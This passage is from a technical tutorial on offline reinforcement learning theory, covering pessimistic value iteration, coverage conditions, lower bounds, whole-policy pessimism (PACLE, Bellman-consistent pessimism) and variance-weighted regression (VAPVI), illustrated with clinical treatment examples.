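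Some methods that combine offline and online data do not use a lower bound. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) considers a log from an environment that may differ from the one where the learner will act, such as sales records of older products when planning stock for a new one. In a *linear mixture MDP*, known features describe each combination of state, action and next state, and a single unknown vector of d weights determines all the transition probabilities. The algorithm keeps two ellipsoids for this vector. One uses only online data. The other uses both sources, and its radius is enlarged by a known bound on the difference between the environments. The algorithm plans optimistically over the weights that lie in both ellipsoids.

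The online ellipsoid provides the same protection as the lower bound in LinOtO. If the log is misleading or thin, the enlarged ellipsoid excludes little, and the guarantee matches that of a purely online learner. If the log covers every direction well, has on the order of K² trajectories, and comes from an environment within about 1/K of the new one, the total loss over K online episodes falls from order √K to order log K. Zhang and Sinclair argue against pessimism in the offline phase of this setting because the best policy in the old environment can perform poorly in the new one.

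## What the penalty guarantees about the learned policy

PEVI's value estimates are lower bounds on what the learned policy achieves. That alone is a weak guarantee, because an estimate of 0 everywhere would also be a lower bound. We also need to know how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one.

### Three sources of loss

Call the learned policy π̂ and the best policy π⋆. The *one-step error* at step h is the true backup of V̂ₕ₊₁ minus the estimate that the learner uses:

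ιₕ(s,a) = E[ r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) | s,a ] − Q̂ₕ(s,a).

It is positive where the learner underestimates and negative where it overestimates. To see how these errors build up, add and subtract V̂₁ in the suboptimality:

V⋆₁ − V₁^π̂ = ( V⋆₁ − V̂₁ ) + ( V̂₁ − V₁^π̂ ).

V̂ and V^π̂ both use the action that π̂ picks, so their difference at step h is −ιₕ plus their average difference at the next state. Unrolling this to the last step leaves minus the sum of the one-step errors along the path of π̂. Comparing V⋆ with V̂ works the same way along the path of π⋆, except that the two policies may pick different actions, which adds a difference between two values of Q̂. In their 2020 paper, Jin and colleagues name the three resulting terms:

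suboptimality = − Σₕ E_π̂[ ιₕ(sₕ,aₕ) ]  (*spurious correlation*)

+ Σₕ E_π⋆[ ιₕ(sₕ,aₕ) ]  (*intrinsic uncertainty*)

+ Σₕ E_π⋆[ Q̂ₕ(sₕ, π⋆(sₕ)) − Q̂ₕ(sₕ, π̂(sₕ)) ]  (*optimisation error*).

Each average is over the states that new patients would pass through under the named policy, with the estimates held fixed. If the learner maximises Q̂, the optimisation error is never positive, because π̂ picks the action with the highest Q̂ in every state.

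Only the spurious correlation is measured along the learned policy's path, and the same log determines both that path and the errors along it. The best policy depends only on the process, so noise in the log can't steer it towards the errors. In the log with 51 actions, the greedy learner overestimates its choice by about 2.25, and an optimisation error of about −1.75 brings the total down to the actual loss of 0.5.

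### From error bars to a bound on the loss

Suppose the penalty Γ is at least as large as the estimation error |φᵀŵ − E[ r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) | s,a ]| for all states, actions and steps. The bound on the loss then takes four steps:

1. The one-step error is never negative. The previous section showed this when it proved that Q̂ lies below the true backup.
2. The upper clip never takes effect. The penalised estimate φᵀŵ − Γ is at most the true backup, which is at most H − h + 1. Clipping can therefore only raise the estimate, so Q̂ ≥ φᵀŵ − Γ.
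3. The one-step error is at most 2Γ. By step 2, it is at most the true backup minus φᵀŵ, plus Γ, and the difference between the backup and φᵀŵ is itself at most Γ.
4. By step 1, the spurious correlation is at most zero, and so is the optimisation error. Only the intrinsic uncertainty remains, and step 3 bounds it.

The result is the general theorem of Jin and colleagues:

suboptimality ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π⋆[ Γₕ(sₕ,aₕ) ].

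One Γ covers the estimation error and the other covers the penalty itself. The theorem does not require linearity, only a valid Γ.

To check this on the three-treatment example, suppose the true means are 0.3 for drug A, 0.72 for the combination and 0.8 for drug B, and let β = 1.

| Treatment | True value | Penalised estimate | One-step error | Twice the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.216 |
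| Combination | 0.72 | 0.483 | 0.237 | 0.380 |
| B alone | 0.80 | 0.369 | 0.431 | 0.684 |

PEVI chooses the combination and loses 0.08 per patient, which is the sum of −0.237 from spurious correlation, 0.431 from intrinsic uncertainty and −0.114 from optimisation error. The theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.684, more than eight times the actual loss. Part of the gap comes from replacing the two negative terms with zero.

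The same argument bounds the loss without a penalty or with a bonus. Without a penalty, the one-step error lies between −Γ and Γ, so the loss is at most the sum of Γ along the path of π̂ plus the sum along the path of π⋆. If Γ is added as a bonus, the one-step error lies between −2Γ and 0, and the loss is at most twice the sum of Γ along the path of π̂. This bound is useful online, where the learner collects new data along its own path, but offline Γ may stay large along the path of π̂.

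### Coverage of the best policy

For linear MDPs, Γ is β times the width, and the theorem becomes

suboptimality ≤ 2β Σₕ E_π⋆[ √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ) ].

If β is set as Jin and colleagues specify and the dataset is compliant, this bound holds with probability at least 1 − ξ for all starting states at once. Poor coverage makes the bound large but does not invalidate it.

In the tabular case with deterministic transitions, the best policy follows a single path. If nₕ is the number of times the log contains the path's state–action pair at step h, the bound is 2β Σₕ 1/√(nₕ + λ). With H = 6, λ = 1 and 399 records of each pair on the path, every step contributes 1/20 and the sum is 0.3. If one of the six pairs had only 3 records, that step alone would contribute 0.5 and the sum would be 0.75. Records of pairs off the path do not affect the sum.

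Jin and colleagues call this the *oracle property*, after a term from variable selection in statistics. The learner does as well, up to the multiplier, as if it had been given the best path and only had to estimate the values there. The learned policy can therefore be far better than the policy that produced the log. If 399 of 10,000 patients at each step received the best treatment and the rest received a poor one, the average outcome in the log would be bad, but the bound would depend only on the 399.

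No single patient has to follow the best policy from start to finish, because the bound sums the widths at each step. One group of patients can supply the evidence for step 1 and another for step 2. Jiang and Xie contrast this with importance sampling, which reweights whole trajectories. If a coin flip chose between two treatments at every step, the weight on a trajectory that matches a given plan would be 2ᴴ, which is 64 for six steps and over a billion for thirty. They call this exponential growth the *curse of horizon*.

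Much of the older theory assumed *all-policy coverage*, in which the log covers whatever any policy might do. The bound above needs only *single-policy coverage*. The tutorial by Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, measures it for tabular problems by the largest ratio

C⋆ = max over (s,a) of d⋆(s,a) / dᵇ(s,a),

where d⋆ is how often the best policy visits a pair and dᵇ is how often the pair appears in the log. C⋆ is 1 if the log comes from the best policy itself. In problems with S states and a discount factor γ, a version of VI-LCB whose penalty uses the variance of the next value needs on the order of S·C⋆/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions to get within ε of the best policy. No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The number can be far smaller than the number of transition probabilities, so the learner can find a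 good policy without a reliable model of the whole process.

With linear features, the coverage requirement is weaker than a finite C⋆. In the three-treatment example, nobody received B alone, so C⋆ is infinite, but the width for B is still 0.342 because records of the combination provide information about B. Adding a record never increases a width, because it adds φφᵀ to Λ, which can only shrink Λ⁻¹.

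### How fast the loss shrinks

To turn the sum of widths into a rate, Jin and colleagues assume that the log covers the best policy in the following sense. Let Σ⋆ₕ be the average of φφᵀ over the decisions that the best policy makes at step h. For some constant c† > 0, every starting state and every direction q,

qᵀΛₕq ≥ ‖q‖² + c†K · qᵀΣ⋆ₕq.

In each direction, the log contains at least a fraction c† of the data that K patients treated by the best policy would have produced.

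If ℓ₁, …, ℓ_d are the eigenvalues of Σ⋆ₕ, the average width on the best policy's path is at most

√( Σⱼ ℓⱼ / (1 + c†Kℓⱼ) ) ≤ √( d / (c†K) ),

because each term in the sum is below 1/(c†K). Multiplying by the H steps and by 2β, where β is of order dH up to logarithms, gives a loss of order

d^(3/2) H² / √K.

Directions that the best policy never visits have ℓⱼ = 0 and contribute nothing. If Σ⋆ₕ has rank at most r, the factor √d from the widths becomes √r, and the rate improves to d√r·H²/√K. With d = 50 and r = 5, the bound is the same with a tenth as many patients. A low rank does not reduce the remaining factor d, which comes from β, because β has to cover predictions in all d directions.

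Fitting each step on its own fold of patients changes the rate to dH^(5/2)/√K. Data that covers more than the best policy doesn't improve the order of the rate. The eigenvalues of the average φφᵀ under the behaviour policy add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/d. Even when the smallest is within a constant factor of 1/d, meaning the data covers all directions nearly evenly, Jin and colleagues again obtain a rate of d^(3/2)H²/√K.

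Guaranteeing a loss below 0.6, a tenth of the largest possible value, would require data from about 35 trillion patients. This assumes the dimensions of the septic-shock log, perfect coverage (c† = 1) and the published β with c = 22.

### A lower bound for every method

Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on widths in general. For any algorithm, there are a linear MDP and a compliant log for which the ratio of the loss to the sum of widths along the best policy's path averages at least some positive constant.

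The hard example has a start state, a good state and a bad state. The action at step 1 determines the probability of reaching the good state. The patient then stays in the state reached, whatever the clinician does, and earns 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one. Each first action and each of the two final states has its own feature, so a problem with A actions has d = A + 2. In one version, action 1 reaches the good state with probability p⋆ and all other actions reach it with a slightly lower probability p. In the other version, action 2 is the better one.

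The proof sets the gap p⋆ − p so small that no learner can reliably tell the two versions apart from the log. If 100 patients received each of the two candidate actions, the construction uses p⋆ ≈ 0.511 and p ≈ 0.489, a gap of less than a third of the standard error of the observed difference. Any learner's probabilities of choosing wrongly in the two versions add up to at least one half, so in one of them it chooses wrongly at least a quarter of the time. With H = 6, a wrong choice causes a loss of 5 × 0.0217 ≈ 0.108, so the average loss in that version is at least 0.027.

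If no other action has any records and about half the patients reach each final state, the widths along the best path add up to 0.60. The loss is then at least 4.5 per cent of that sum. With more patients, both the loss and the widths shrink like 1/√n, so the percentage stays about the same.

The upper bound multiplies the sum of widths by 2β and the lower bound multiplies it by a constant, so they differ by a factor of order β, which is dH up to logarithms. With 50 features and six steps, dH is 300, and making up for that factor with more data would take 90,000 times as many patients. Much of the gap comes from using one general-purpose penalty. For the hard example, Jin and colleagues also design a penalty that is zero after step 1 and scales with H/√n at step 1, where n is the number of records of the best action. This penalty lowers the guaranteed loss from order H²A/√n to order H/√n,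 which matches the example's lower bound up to logarithms. A later section describes penalties that close most of the gap for linear MDPs in general.

### Does the lower bound favour pessimism?

Jin and colleagues conclude that pessimism is minimax optimal up to factors of d and H. (A method is *minimax optimal* if no other method has a smaller worst-case loss, up to constants.) Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, object that this kind of optimality doesn't single out pessimism. They study bandits with k actions, or *arms*, and fixed counts n₁, …, n_k. Their *index rules* choose the arm with the highest

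(sample mean) + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α gives pessimism, a positive α gives optimism, and α = 0 is the greedy rule.

No method can guarantee a worst-case loss below the order of 1/√n_min, where n_min is the fewest records for any arm. The arm with the fewest records may be the best one, in which case the log can't identify it reliably. Xiao and colleagues prove that every index rule with |α| ≤ √(2 log(k/δ)) reaches this order up to logarithmic factors, for a suitably small δ. In the 51-action log, n_min is 1 and the means lie between 0 and 1, so even picking an arm at random is minimax optimal up to a constant. Minimax optimality is therefore too coarse a criterion to rule out the greedy rule, despite the error that rule makes in nearly every log.

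The hard example above has the same limitation. If the two candidate actions have the same number of records, they receive the same penalty, so pessimism, optimism and no adjustment all rank them the same way. The lower bound limits how much any algorithm can improve on PEVI, but it doesn't show that PEVI beats the alternatives.

For individual problems, the three rules have different guarantees. If Δᵢ is the shortfall of arm i from the best arm, and the arms run from best to worst, Xiao and colleagues bound the loss, up to logarithms and a small constant, by the smallest value over i of

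- Δᵢ + 1/√nᵢ for the pessimistic rule,
- Δᵢ + the largest 1/√nⱼ among the arms j worse than i for the optimistic rule,
- Δᵢ + both of these terms for the greedy rule.

Pessimism therefore needs many records of one good arm, while optimism needs many records of every arm worse than some good one. Simulations with 100 arms showed the same pattern. The pessimistic rule did best when the log contained many plays of the best or tenth-best arm and few of the rest. The optimistic rule did best when the log contained few plays of the best arm, or of the ten best, and more of the others.

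The second kind of log is less common when coverage is random. Suppose the log covers m of the k arms heavily, chosen at random, and has one record for each of the others. Xiao and colleagues prove that pessimism then has the smaller bound unless the heavily covered arms are exactly the m worst. For five of ten arms, the chance of that is 1 in 252. For one of two arms, it is one half, and in their two-arm simulations each rule did better half the time. Clinicians presumably choose treatments they believe work, so a log full of only the worst ones is even less likely.

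They also prove that no rule can be close to the best possible on every problem. Their proof uses two arms and a rule that favours arm 1 unless arm 2 looks clearly better. This tilted rule is still minimax optimal, and it does extremely well when arm 1 is better. A mirror-image rule does equally well when arm 2 is better, and no single rule can match both. The ratio of the losses grows exponentially in √n_min, but it is enormous only because both losses are negligible. With 100 records per arm, the proof uses true means of 1 and 0, and the untilted rule picks the wrong arm less than once in a trillion logs.

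### Criteria that do separate the rules

One reply is to judge a rule's loss relative to how hard the problem is. Xiao and colleagues measure difficulty by the error in estimating the best action's value when the best action is already known. The pessimistic rule's loss is at most of order √(log n) times this difficulty on every problem, where n is the total number of records. No such bound holds for the greedy and optimistic rules. In the earlier example with N − 1 records of the better action and one of the worse, the difficulty shrinks like 1/√N, but the greedy learner's loss stays above 0.075.

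Jin and colleagues' lower bound also divides the loss by a measure of difficulty, the widths along the best policy's path. These criteria favour pessimism partly by construction, because they discount a large loss exactly when the best policy is poorly covered, which is when pessimism does badly. A criterion that discounted large losses when the *worse* arms were poorly covered would presumably favour optimism. Xiao and colleagues therefore present their result as a characterisation of pessimism, not as proof that it is the right choice.

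A stronger reply drops the focus on the best policy. The decomposition of the loss never uses the fact that π⋆ is optimal, so the same four steps work for any other policy π:

V₁^π̂ ≥ V₁^π − 2 Σₕ E_π[ Γₕ(sₕ,aₕ) ].

When the error bars hold, this is true for all policies π at once, so the strongest guarantee comes from the policy with the best balance of value and coverage. In the three-treatment example, comparing with B alone guarantees a value of only 0.8 − 0.684 = 0.116, while comparing with the combination guarantees 0.72 − 0.380 = 0.340, even though the combination isn't the best treatment. For bandits, Xiao and colleagues trace the inequality to Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) and suspect that it was already folklore. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, reach a similar conclusion for a more conservative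 Bellman update. In certain settings, this update finds approximately the best policy within the part of the state–action space that the log covers, without assuming that the log covers the best policy overall.

The greedy and optimistic rules have no comparable guarantee, because their bounds include the penalties along the learned policy's path. The difference matters most when π is current practice. A log collected under one fixed behaviour policy always covers that policy, apart from sampling fluctuations, so PEVI's shortfall from current practice is at most of order d^(3/2)H²/√K. A hospital can rely on this bound however poorly its records cover the best treatment, although the constants are as large as before.

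## Penalising a whole policy instead of each action

Each of PEVI's penalties covers the largest error that the ellipsoid permits for a single decision. But a single weight vector determines the errors in all of a policy's decisions, and those errors usually can't all reach their maximum at once. Adding up separate penalties can therefore make PEVI more cautious than the logged data justify.

### Why separate penalties overcharge

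In the log of four transitions with β = 2, the lower bounds were 1.10 for the first prototype and −1.07 for the second. The first prototype's true value can equal its bound only if the true weights are about (1.10, 0.97), and the second's can only if they are about (2.44, −1.07), so the two values can't both equal their bounds.

Suppose a policy meets the two prototypes equally often. The lowest average value that any weight vector in the ellipsoid gives this policy is 0.51, whereas the separate lower bounds for the two prototypes average 0.02. Clipping the negative bound to 0 raises the average of the separate bounds to 0.55. But excluding weight vectors that give negative values also raises the policy's lowest average, to 0.64.

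In general, let φ̄ be the average feature vector that a policy π meets at some step. The error in the policy's average prediction is φ̄ᵀ(w − ŵ), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by β times the width of φ̄. PEVI applies the same inequality to each decision first and averages afterwards. The width is a convex function of φ, so Jensen's inequality gives

√(φ̄ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̄) ≤ E_π[ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) ].

The two sides are equal if the policy always visits the same feature vector, but the gap can be large if it visits many different ones. Suppose it visits m orthogonal unit vectors equally often, and the log holds n effective observations of each. Every width is 1/√n, so the average width is also 1/√n. The average feature vector has a component of 1/m along each of the m vectors, so its squared width is m × (1/m²)/n = 1/(mn) and its width is 1/√(mn). With m = 25 and n = 100, the average width is 0.1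 and the width of the average feature vector is 0.02. The second is smaller because the 25 estimates have separate errors, which partly cancel in the average.

The gap can also grow without limit. Suppose a drug has a low, a standard and a high dose, with features (−1, 1)/√2, (0, 1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2, and all 198 patients in the log received the standard dose. With λ = 1, the low and high doses each have a width of 0.71, however many more patients receive the standard dose. But a policy that chooses between low and high by a fair coin toss has the same average feature as the standard dose, so its width is only 0.07. The linear model implies that, relative to the standard dose, the gain from one dose cancels the loss from the other, so the log covers the coin toss as well as it covers current practice. If both changes in dose harmed patients, the model's estimate for the coin toss would be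 badly wrong, and the log has no data on either dose that could show the error.

### The lowest value consistent with the log

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, score each policy as a whole. For each policy, they keep every candidate Q-function that roughly satisfies that policy's Bellman equation on the logged transitions. The policy's score is its lowest value at the starting state under any of these functions, and the learner picks the policy with the highest score.

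As in the section on ridge regression, the squared error of a candidate f includes the variance of its own targets, so Xie and colleagues subtract an estimate of that variance. If L(g; f) is the mean squared difference between g(s,a) and the targets r + V_f(s′) built from f, the candidate's error is

L(f; f) − min_g L(g; f),

where g ranges over the same class of functions as f. The candidates whose error is below a threshold form the *version space* of π. For a linear candidate φᵀu, the best g is the least-squares fit to the targets that u produces. With ŵ(u) for the weights of this fit, the error is

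(u − ŵ(u))ᵀ ( Σφφᵀ ) (u − ŵ(u)) / n,

so u must lie in an ellipsoid around the weights that its own targets imply.

If every policy's true Q-function is in its version space, the learned policy's true value is at least its score. That score is at least the score of any other policy π, because the learner picks the policy with the highest score. The loss relative to π is therefore at most π's true value minus π's score. Jiang and Xie show that, in the linear case, this difference depends on how well the log covers the single direction φ̄.

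The method also needs a smaller multiplier. Because the value function contains no penalty, the candidates stay linear, and the grid has to cover d weights instead of a d × d matrix. This reduces the radius by a factor of √d. If the number of actions is finite and small, Xie and colleagues' method therefore needs fewer transitions than PEVI by a factor of order d.

The conference paper stated that result for greedy policies, but the proof contained a mistake, and repairing it would have made the bound depend on the number of actions. The corrected version of *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses *softmax* policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to exp(φᵀθ) for some vector θ. Its linear bound uses the average width, so the gain comes entirely from the multiplier.

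Finding the policy with the best score is still difficult, because every policy has its own version space and evaluating them one at a time is impractical. The same paper instead proposes pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), which improves one policy gradually. The bound on its loss shrinks more slowly than the usual 1/√n, at a rate of n^(−1/3) for linear functions and n^(−1/5) in general. Halving the bound therefore takes 8 or 32 times as much data, respectively, instead of 4 times.

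### A higher guarantee can mean a worse treatment

Scoring whole policies can change the decision. In the three-treatment example with β = 2.785, the lower bounds were 0.144 for the combination and 0.007 for drug A alone, so PEVI gives everyone the combination. When whole policies are scored, the best one gives A to about 40 per cent of patients and the combination to the rest. Its lower bound is 0.182, because the log contains much more information about A and mixing the treatments reduces the uncertainty about the average, as diversifying a portfolio does.

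If the true means are 0.3 for A and 0.72 for the combination, the mixture averages 0.55 per patient, which is worse than the combination even though the mixture has the higher guarantee. At β = 1, both methods give everyone the combination.

### PACLE

*Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) solves the search problem for linear functions. Its algorithm, PACLE (Pessimistic Actor Critic for Learning without Exploration), alternates between a *critic*, which scores the current policy, and an *actor*, which improves it. It assumes that the backup of a linear Q-function under any softmax policy is linear, which is a weaker condition than a linear MDP.

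The critic starts from the policy-evaluation recursion ŵₕ = θ̂ₕ + M̂ₕŵₕ₊₁. It adds an adjustable error ξₕ at each step and solves

minimise φ̄₁ᵀw₁ subject to wₕ = θ̂ₕ + M̂ₕwₕ₊₁ + ξₕ and √(ξₕᵀΛₕξₕ) ≤ α,

with a limit on the length of each wₕ. Here α is a confidence radius for the policy's own regressions. If α is large enough, the errors ξₕ that would exactly correct the regressions are among those allowed, so the minimum can't exceed the policy's true value. A linear objective with constraints of this kind is a *second-order cone program*, which standard software solves efficiently.

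If the length limits don't bind, the solution has a simple form. Start with φ̂₁ = φ̄₁ and compute φ̂ₕ₊₁ = M̂ₕᵀφ̂ₕ, which estimates the policy's average feature at each later step. The score is then

(plain estimate of the policy's value) − α Σₕ √(φ̂ₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ̂ₕ).

PACLE in effect charges the policy one penalty per step.

The actor starts with all actions equally likely and adds a small multiple of the critic's weights to θ after each round. It can't switch straight to the greedy policy, because the critic's weights apply only to the policy the critic has just scored. After T rounds, PACLE returns a mixture that draws one of the T policies at random for each new patient and follows it to the end.

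With values scaled to at most 1, Zanette and colleagues prove that the loss relative to any policy π is at most

2α Σₕ √(φ̄ₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ̄ₕ) + 4H√(log|A|/T),

where α is of order √d, up to logarithms. The second term is the price of stopping after T rounds. They also prove that no method can guarantee less than a constant times √d Σₕ √(φ̄ₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ̄ₕ), so the first term is the best possible up to logarithms. This lower bound requires a log of at least 2d³H³ transitions, which would be 54 million for the septic-shock problem.

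The bound improves on PEVI's because both the radius and the widths are smaller. Under the coverage condition used for PEVI's rate, the width of φ̄ is at most 1/√(c†K), with no factor of √d. The two changes together lower the rate from d^(3/2)H²/√K to √d·H²/√K. With 50 features, a bound of the same order therefore needs only 1/2,500 as many patients.

The dependence on the horizon H doesn't improve. Zanette and colleagues allow the noise in a single reward to be as large as the whole range of values. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and values can reach H, the noise in a single reward is much smaller, so their lower bound doesn't rule out a better dependence on H.

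### The price of the smaller penalty

PEVI makes one pass through the steps, while PACLE needs enough rounds T to make the term 4H√(log|A|/T) small as well. With six steps and two actions, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 40,000 rounds. On the septic-shock log, recomputing the matrices M̂ₕ in every round takes about 1.8 trillion multiplications in total, excluding the cone programs, compared with 145 million for all of PEVI. An ordinary computer can still do this, and fewer rounds may be enough in practice. Storing the policies takes 12 million numbers instead of 15,000.

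PACLE's score is a lower bound only at the starting state, and its values in later states can be too high, whereas PEVI's values are lower bounds in every state. A hospital could average the objective over arriving patients, but the guarantee would then apply only to the average, and a small group of patients could still have poor results.

The offline problem is still easier to solve than its online counterpart. The offline critic minimises a linear function over a convex set, whereas an optimistic online learner maximises value over both policies and the value functions consistent with its data. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) notes that statistically efficient online methods of this kind must solve nonconvex problems at every step, even with linear functions.

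Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace softmax policies with policies that add Gaussian noise to a weight vector and then take the best action under the noisy weights. This extends PACLE's approach to problems where only the greedy backups of linear functions are linear. The running time is polynomial in d, H and the size of the dataset, and the guarantee again depends on the average feature.

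Large action sets are harder to handle with PACLE than with PEVI. PEVI only has to find the best action at each logged next state. For a continuous dose, this is easy if the features are linear in the dose, because the penalised estimate is then concave. PACLE's guarantee contains log|A|, which is infinite for a continuous dose.

*Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) removes this obstacle for PSPI, whose actor uses the same kind of update. It replaces log|A| with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy to the comparison policy, averaged over the states that the comparison policy visits. If the starting policy draws doses from a normal distribution, a comparison policy with the same spread and a mean dose one standard deviation higher has a divergence of 0.5. That is less than log 2 ≈ 0.69, the value of log|A| for two discrete actions. But a policy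 that always gives one exact dose has an infinite divergence, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Li and colleagues also study policies with their own parameters, such as a separate neural network, where changing the action in one state also changes it in others. They construct two one-step problems and show that every update in a broad class based on the logged states fails on at least one of them, even with infinite data and an exact critic. An update that improves the policy in states common in the log can make it worse in the states that matter for the comparison policy.

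Their remedy is another regression. One of their two updates fits the critic's *advantages*, the differences between each action's value and the policy's average, as a linear function of the gradient of the log-probability that the policy gives each action. The error that remains as the logged data grows measures how poorly the policy's parameters can express these advantages, and it appears in the guarantee. For softmax policies with the critic's own features, this error is zero and the fit returns the critic's weights, so the update is the same as PACLE's.

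## Weighting transitions by their variance

PACLE's bound depends less on the number of features than PEVI's, but it still grows like H². Lowering the dependence on the horizon requires accounting for the noise in the Bellman targets. Most of this noise comes from the variance of the next-step value, which differs between states and actions. Ridge regression gives every transition the same weight regardless, and the confidence radius then uses the largest possible noise, σ = H, for all of them.

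### What equal weights cost

In a new version of the two-prototype example, patients in the first prototype move to a state worth 1.5 or 3.5 with equal probability, and patients in the second move to a state worth 0 or 5 with equal probability. The next state's value averages 2.5 for both, but its variance is 1 for the first prototype, 6.25 for the second, and 3.625 for an equal mixture. The log holds 100 patients of each prototype and 100 who are equal mixtures of the two. The example ignores rewards and the ridge term.

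Least squares with equal weights then estimates the first prototype's value with a variance of 0.0127. A plain average over that prototype's own 100 patients has a variance of 0.0100, so the other 200 patients make the estimate worse. If we divide each squared error by the variance of its target, the variance of the estimate falls to 0.0095. We would need a third more patients to match that with equal weights.

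Statisticians call unequal noise *heteroscedastic*. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) uses weighted regression to account for such noise in an online problem, and notes that the weights also tighten the confidence intervals.

Variance weighting can reduce the total penalty more over a long horizon, because the noise can't be at its maximum at every step. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. By the law of total variance, the average variances of the next-step value along the best policy's path therefore sum to at most H²/4 over the H steps. Their standard deviations add up to at most √(H × H²/4), or H^(3/2)/2. The sum of penalties proportional to the standard deviation thus grows like H^(3/2), whereas the sum of H penalties of size H grows like H².

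### Variance-aware pessimistic value iteration

Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, turned this into an algorithm called VAPVI (variance-aware pessimistic value iteration). Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári had used variance weights for online learning in 2021, and Min and colleagues had used them that year to evaluate a given policy offline. VAPVI splits the log into two halves of K trajectories each, a variance half and a main half. It then works backwards through the steps like PEVI:

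1. On the variance half, run two ordinary ridge regressions on φ, one to predict V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) and one to predict its square. Clip both predictions to their possible ranges.
2. Subtract the square of the predicted value from the predicted square. The result estimates the variance. Replace it with 1 if it is smaller, and call it σ̂²(s,a).
3. On the main half, build the weighted covariance matrix W = Σφφᵀ/σ̂² + λI and fit ŵ = W⁻¹ Σφ(r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′))/σ̂².
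4. Compute the penalty Γ = C√d·√(φᵀW⁻¹φ) + 2H³√d/K, where C is a constant.
5. Subtract the penalty, clip, and choose the best action, as in PEVI.

Both regressions on the variance half are correctly specified, because in a linear MDP the expected value of any function of the next state, including V̂ and its square, is linear in φ. The variance is generally not linear in φ. For the equal mixture above, the predicted square is 9.875 and the predicted value is 2.5, so the variance is 9.875 − 2.5² = 3.625.

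The floor of 1 stops a transition with a tiny estimated variance from dominating the fit. It also allows for noise in the reward, which step 1 leaves out. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so this omission has only a constant-factor effect.

Dividing by σ̂ gives the noise in every target a standard deviation of about 1. A Bernstein-type version of the self-normalised bound, which uses the variance of the noise instead of its range, then gives a radius of order √d, compared with √d·H from the ordinary bound for a fixed value function. Yin and colleagues point out that the Bernstein inequality wouldn't help without the weights.

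The factor H now enters through the matrix W. Since σ̂² is at most H², the weighted width √(φᵀW⁻¹φ) is at most H times the ordinary width. It approaches that limit only if the relevant targets are nearly as noisy as possible.

### The guarantee

With high probability, and under conditions described below, the theorem bounds VAPVI's loss by a term of order

√d Σₕ E_π⋆[ √(φᵀW⋆ₕ⁻¹φ) ],

up to logarithms, plus 2H⁴√d/K. The matrix W⋆ₕ uses the true variance of the best policy's next-step value, again with a floor of 1. The theorem also compares the learned policy with every other policy, with the variance of V̂ in place of that of V⋆.

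In the tabular case, the bound grows like H^(3/2), while PEVI's grows like H². With six steps, PEVI's bound is larger by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, so PEVI would need six times as many patients to get the same bound.

The bound also improves when a step is deterministic, because the next-step value then has no variance. The theorem as stated removes a factor of H for these steps. Because of the floor of 1, though, each one still contributes √d times an ordinary width, which shrinks like 1/√K. Yin and colleagues argue that deterministic steps drop out of the main term, so that in a fully deterministic process only the second term remains and the loss shrinks like 1/K, but this argument ignores the floor.

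Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Once K exceeds a constant times d³, for every learner there is a linear MDP on which its expected loss is at least a constant times √d Σₕ √(φ̄ᵀW⋆ₕ⁻¹φ̄), where φ̄ is the best policy's average feature vector and W⋆ₕ has no floor or ridge term. VAPVI's main term has the same form, but with the average width in place of the width of the average feature.

### VAPVI-Improved

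A second version of the algorithm, VAPVI-Improved, aims to close that gap with the penalty

φᵀ | W⁻¹ Σ φᵢ( rᵢ + V̂(s′ᵢ) − fitted valueᵢ )/σ̂ᵢ² | + a term of order dH³/(κK).

The bars take the absolute value of each coordinate, and κ is the smallest eigenvalue, across all steps, of the average φφᵀ under the behaviour policy. The method requires non-negative features because they ensure that φᵀ|v| is at least |φᵀv|, where v is the vector inside the bars. Indicator features and mixing proportions meet this requirement, but measurements centred at zero don't.

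The penalty is linear in φ, so its average over a policy's decisions equals the penalty at the average feature φ̄. The main term in the theorem for VAPVI-Improved therefore contains the width of φ̄. In the tabular case, with S states, A actions and the coverage ratio C⋆ from the section on guarantees, this lowers the bound from √(H³C⋆S²A/K) to √(H³C⋆SA/K). The best possible rate is √(H³C⋆S/K).

The penalty in the printed formula is too small, however. The paper defines the fitted value as the output of the weighted regression itself, so by the normal equations the sum inside the bars equals λŵ and the main term is λφᵀ|W⁻¹ŵ|. With full coverage this term shrinks like 1/K, which is too fast to cover noise that shrinks like 1/√K. If this penalty were valid, the loss would also shrink like 1/K, contradicting the paper's lower bound. The argument does work with the true backup in place of the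 fitted value, but the learner has no access to the true backup and would not need a penalty if it did.

### What the weights require

PEVI's guarantee holds for any compliant log of any size, but VAPVI's requires much more. Its analysis assumes a single behaviour policy, which rules out clinicians changing their practice as results come in. It also assumes κ > 0, meaning that the log covers every feature direction. This fails if no patient received vasopressin and the drug has its own feature. An analyst can then restrict the method to the directions the log covers, but Yin and colleagues note that a constant loss may remain however large the log grows.

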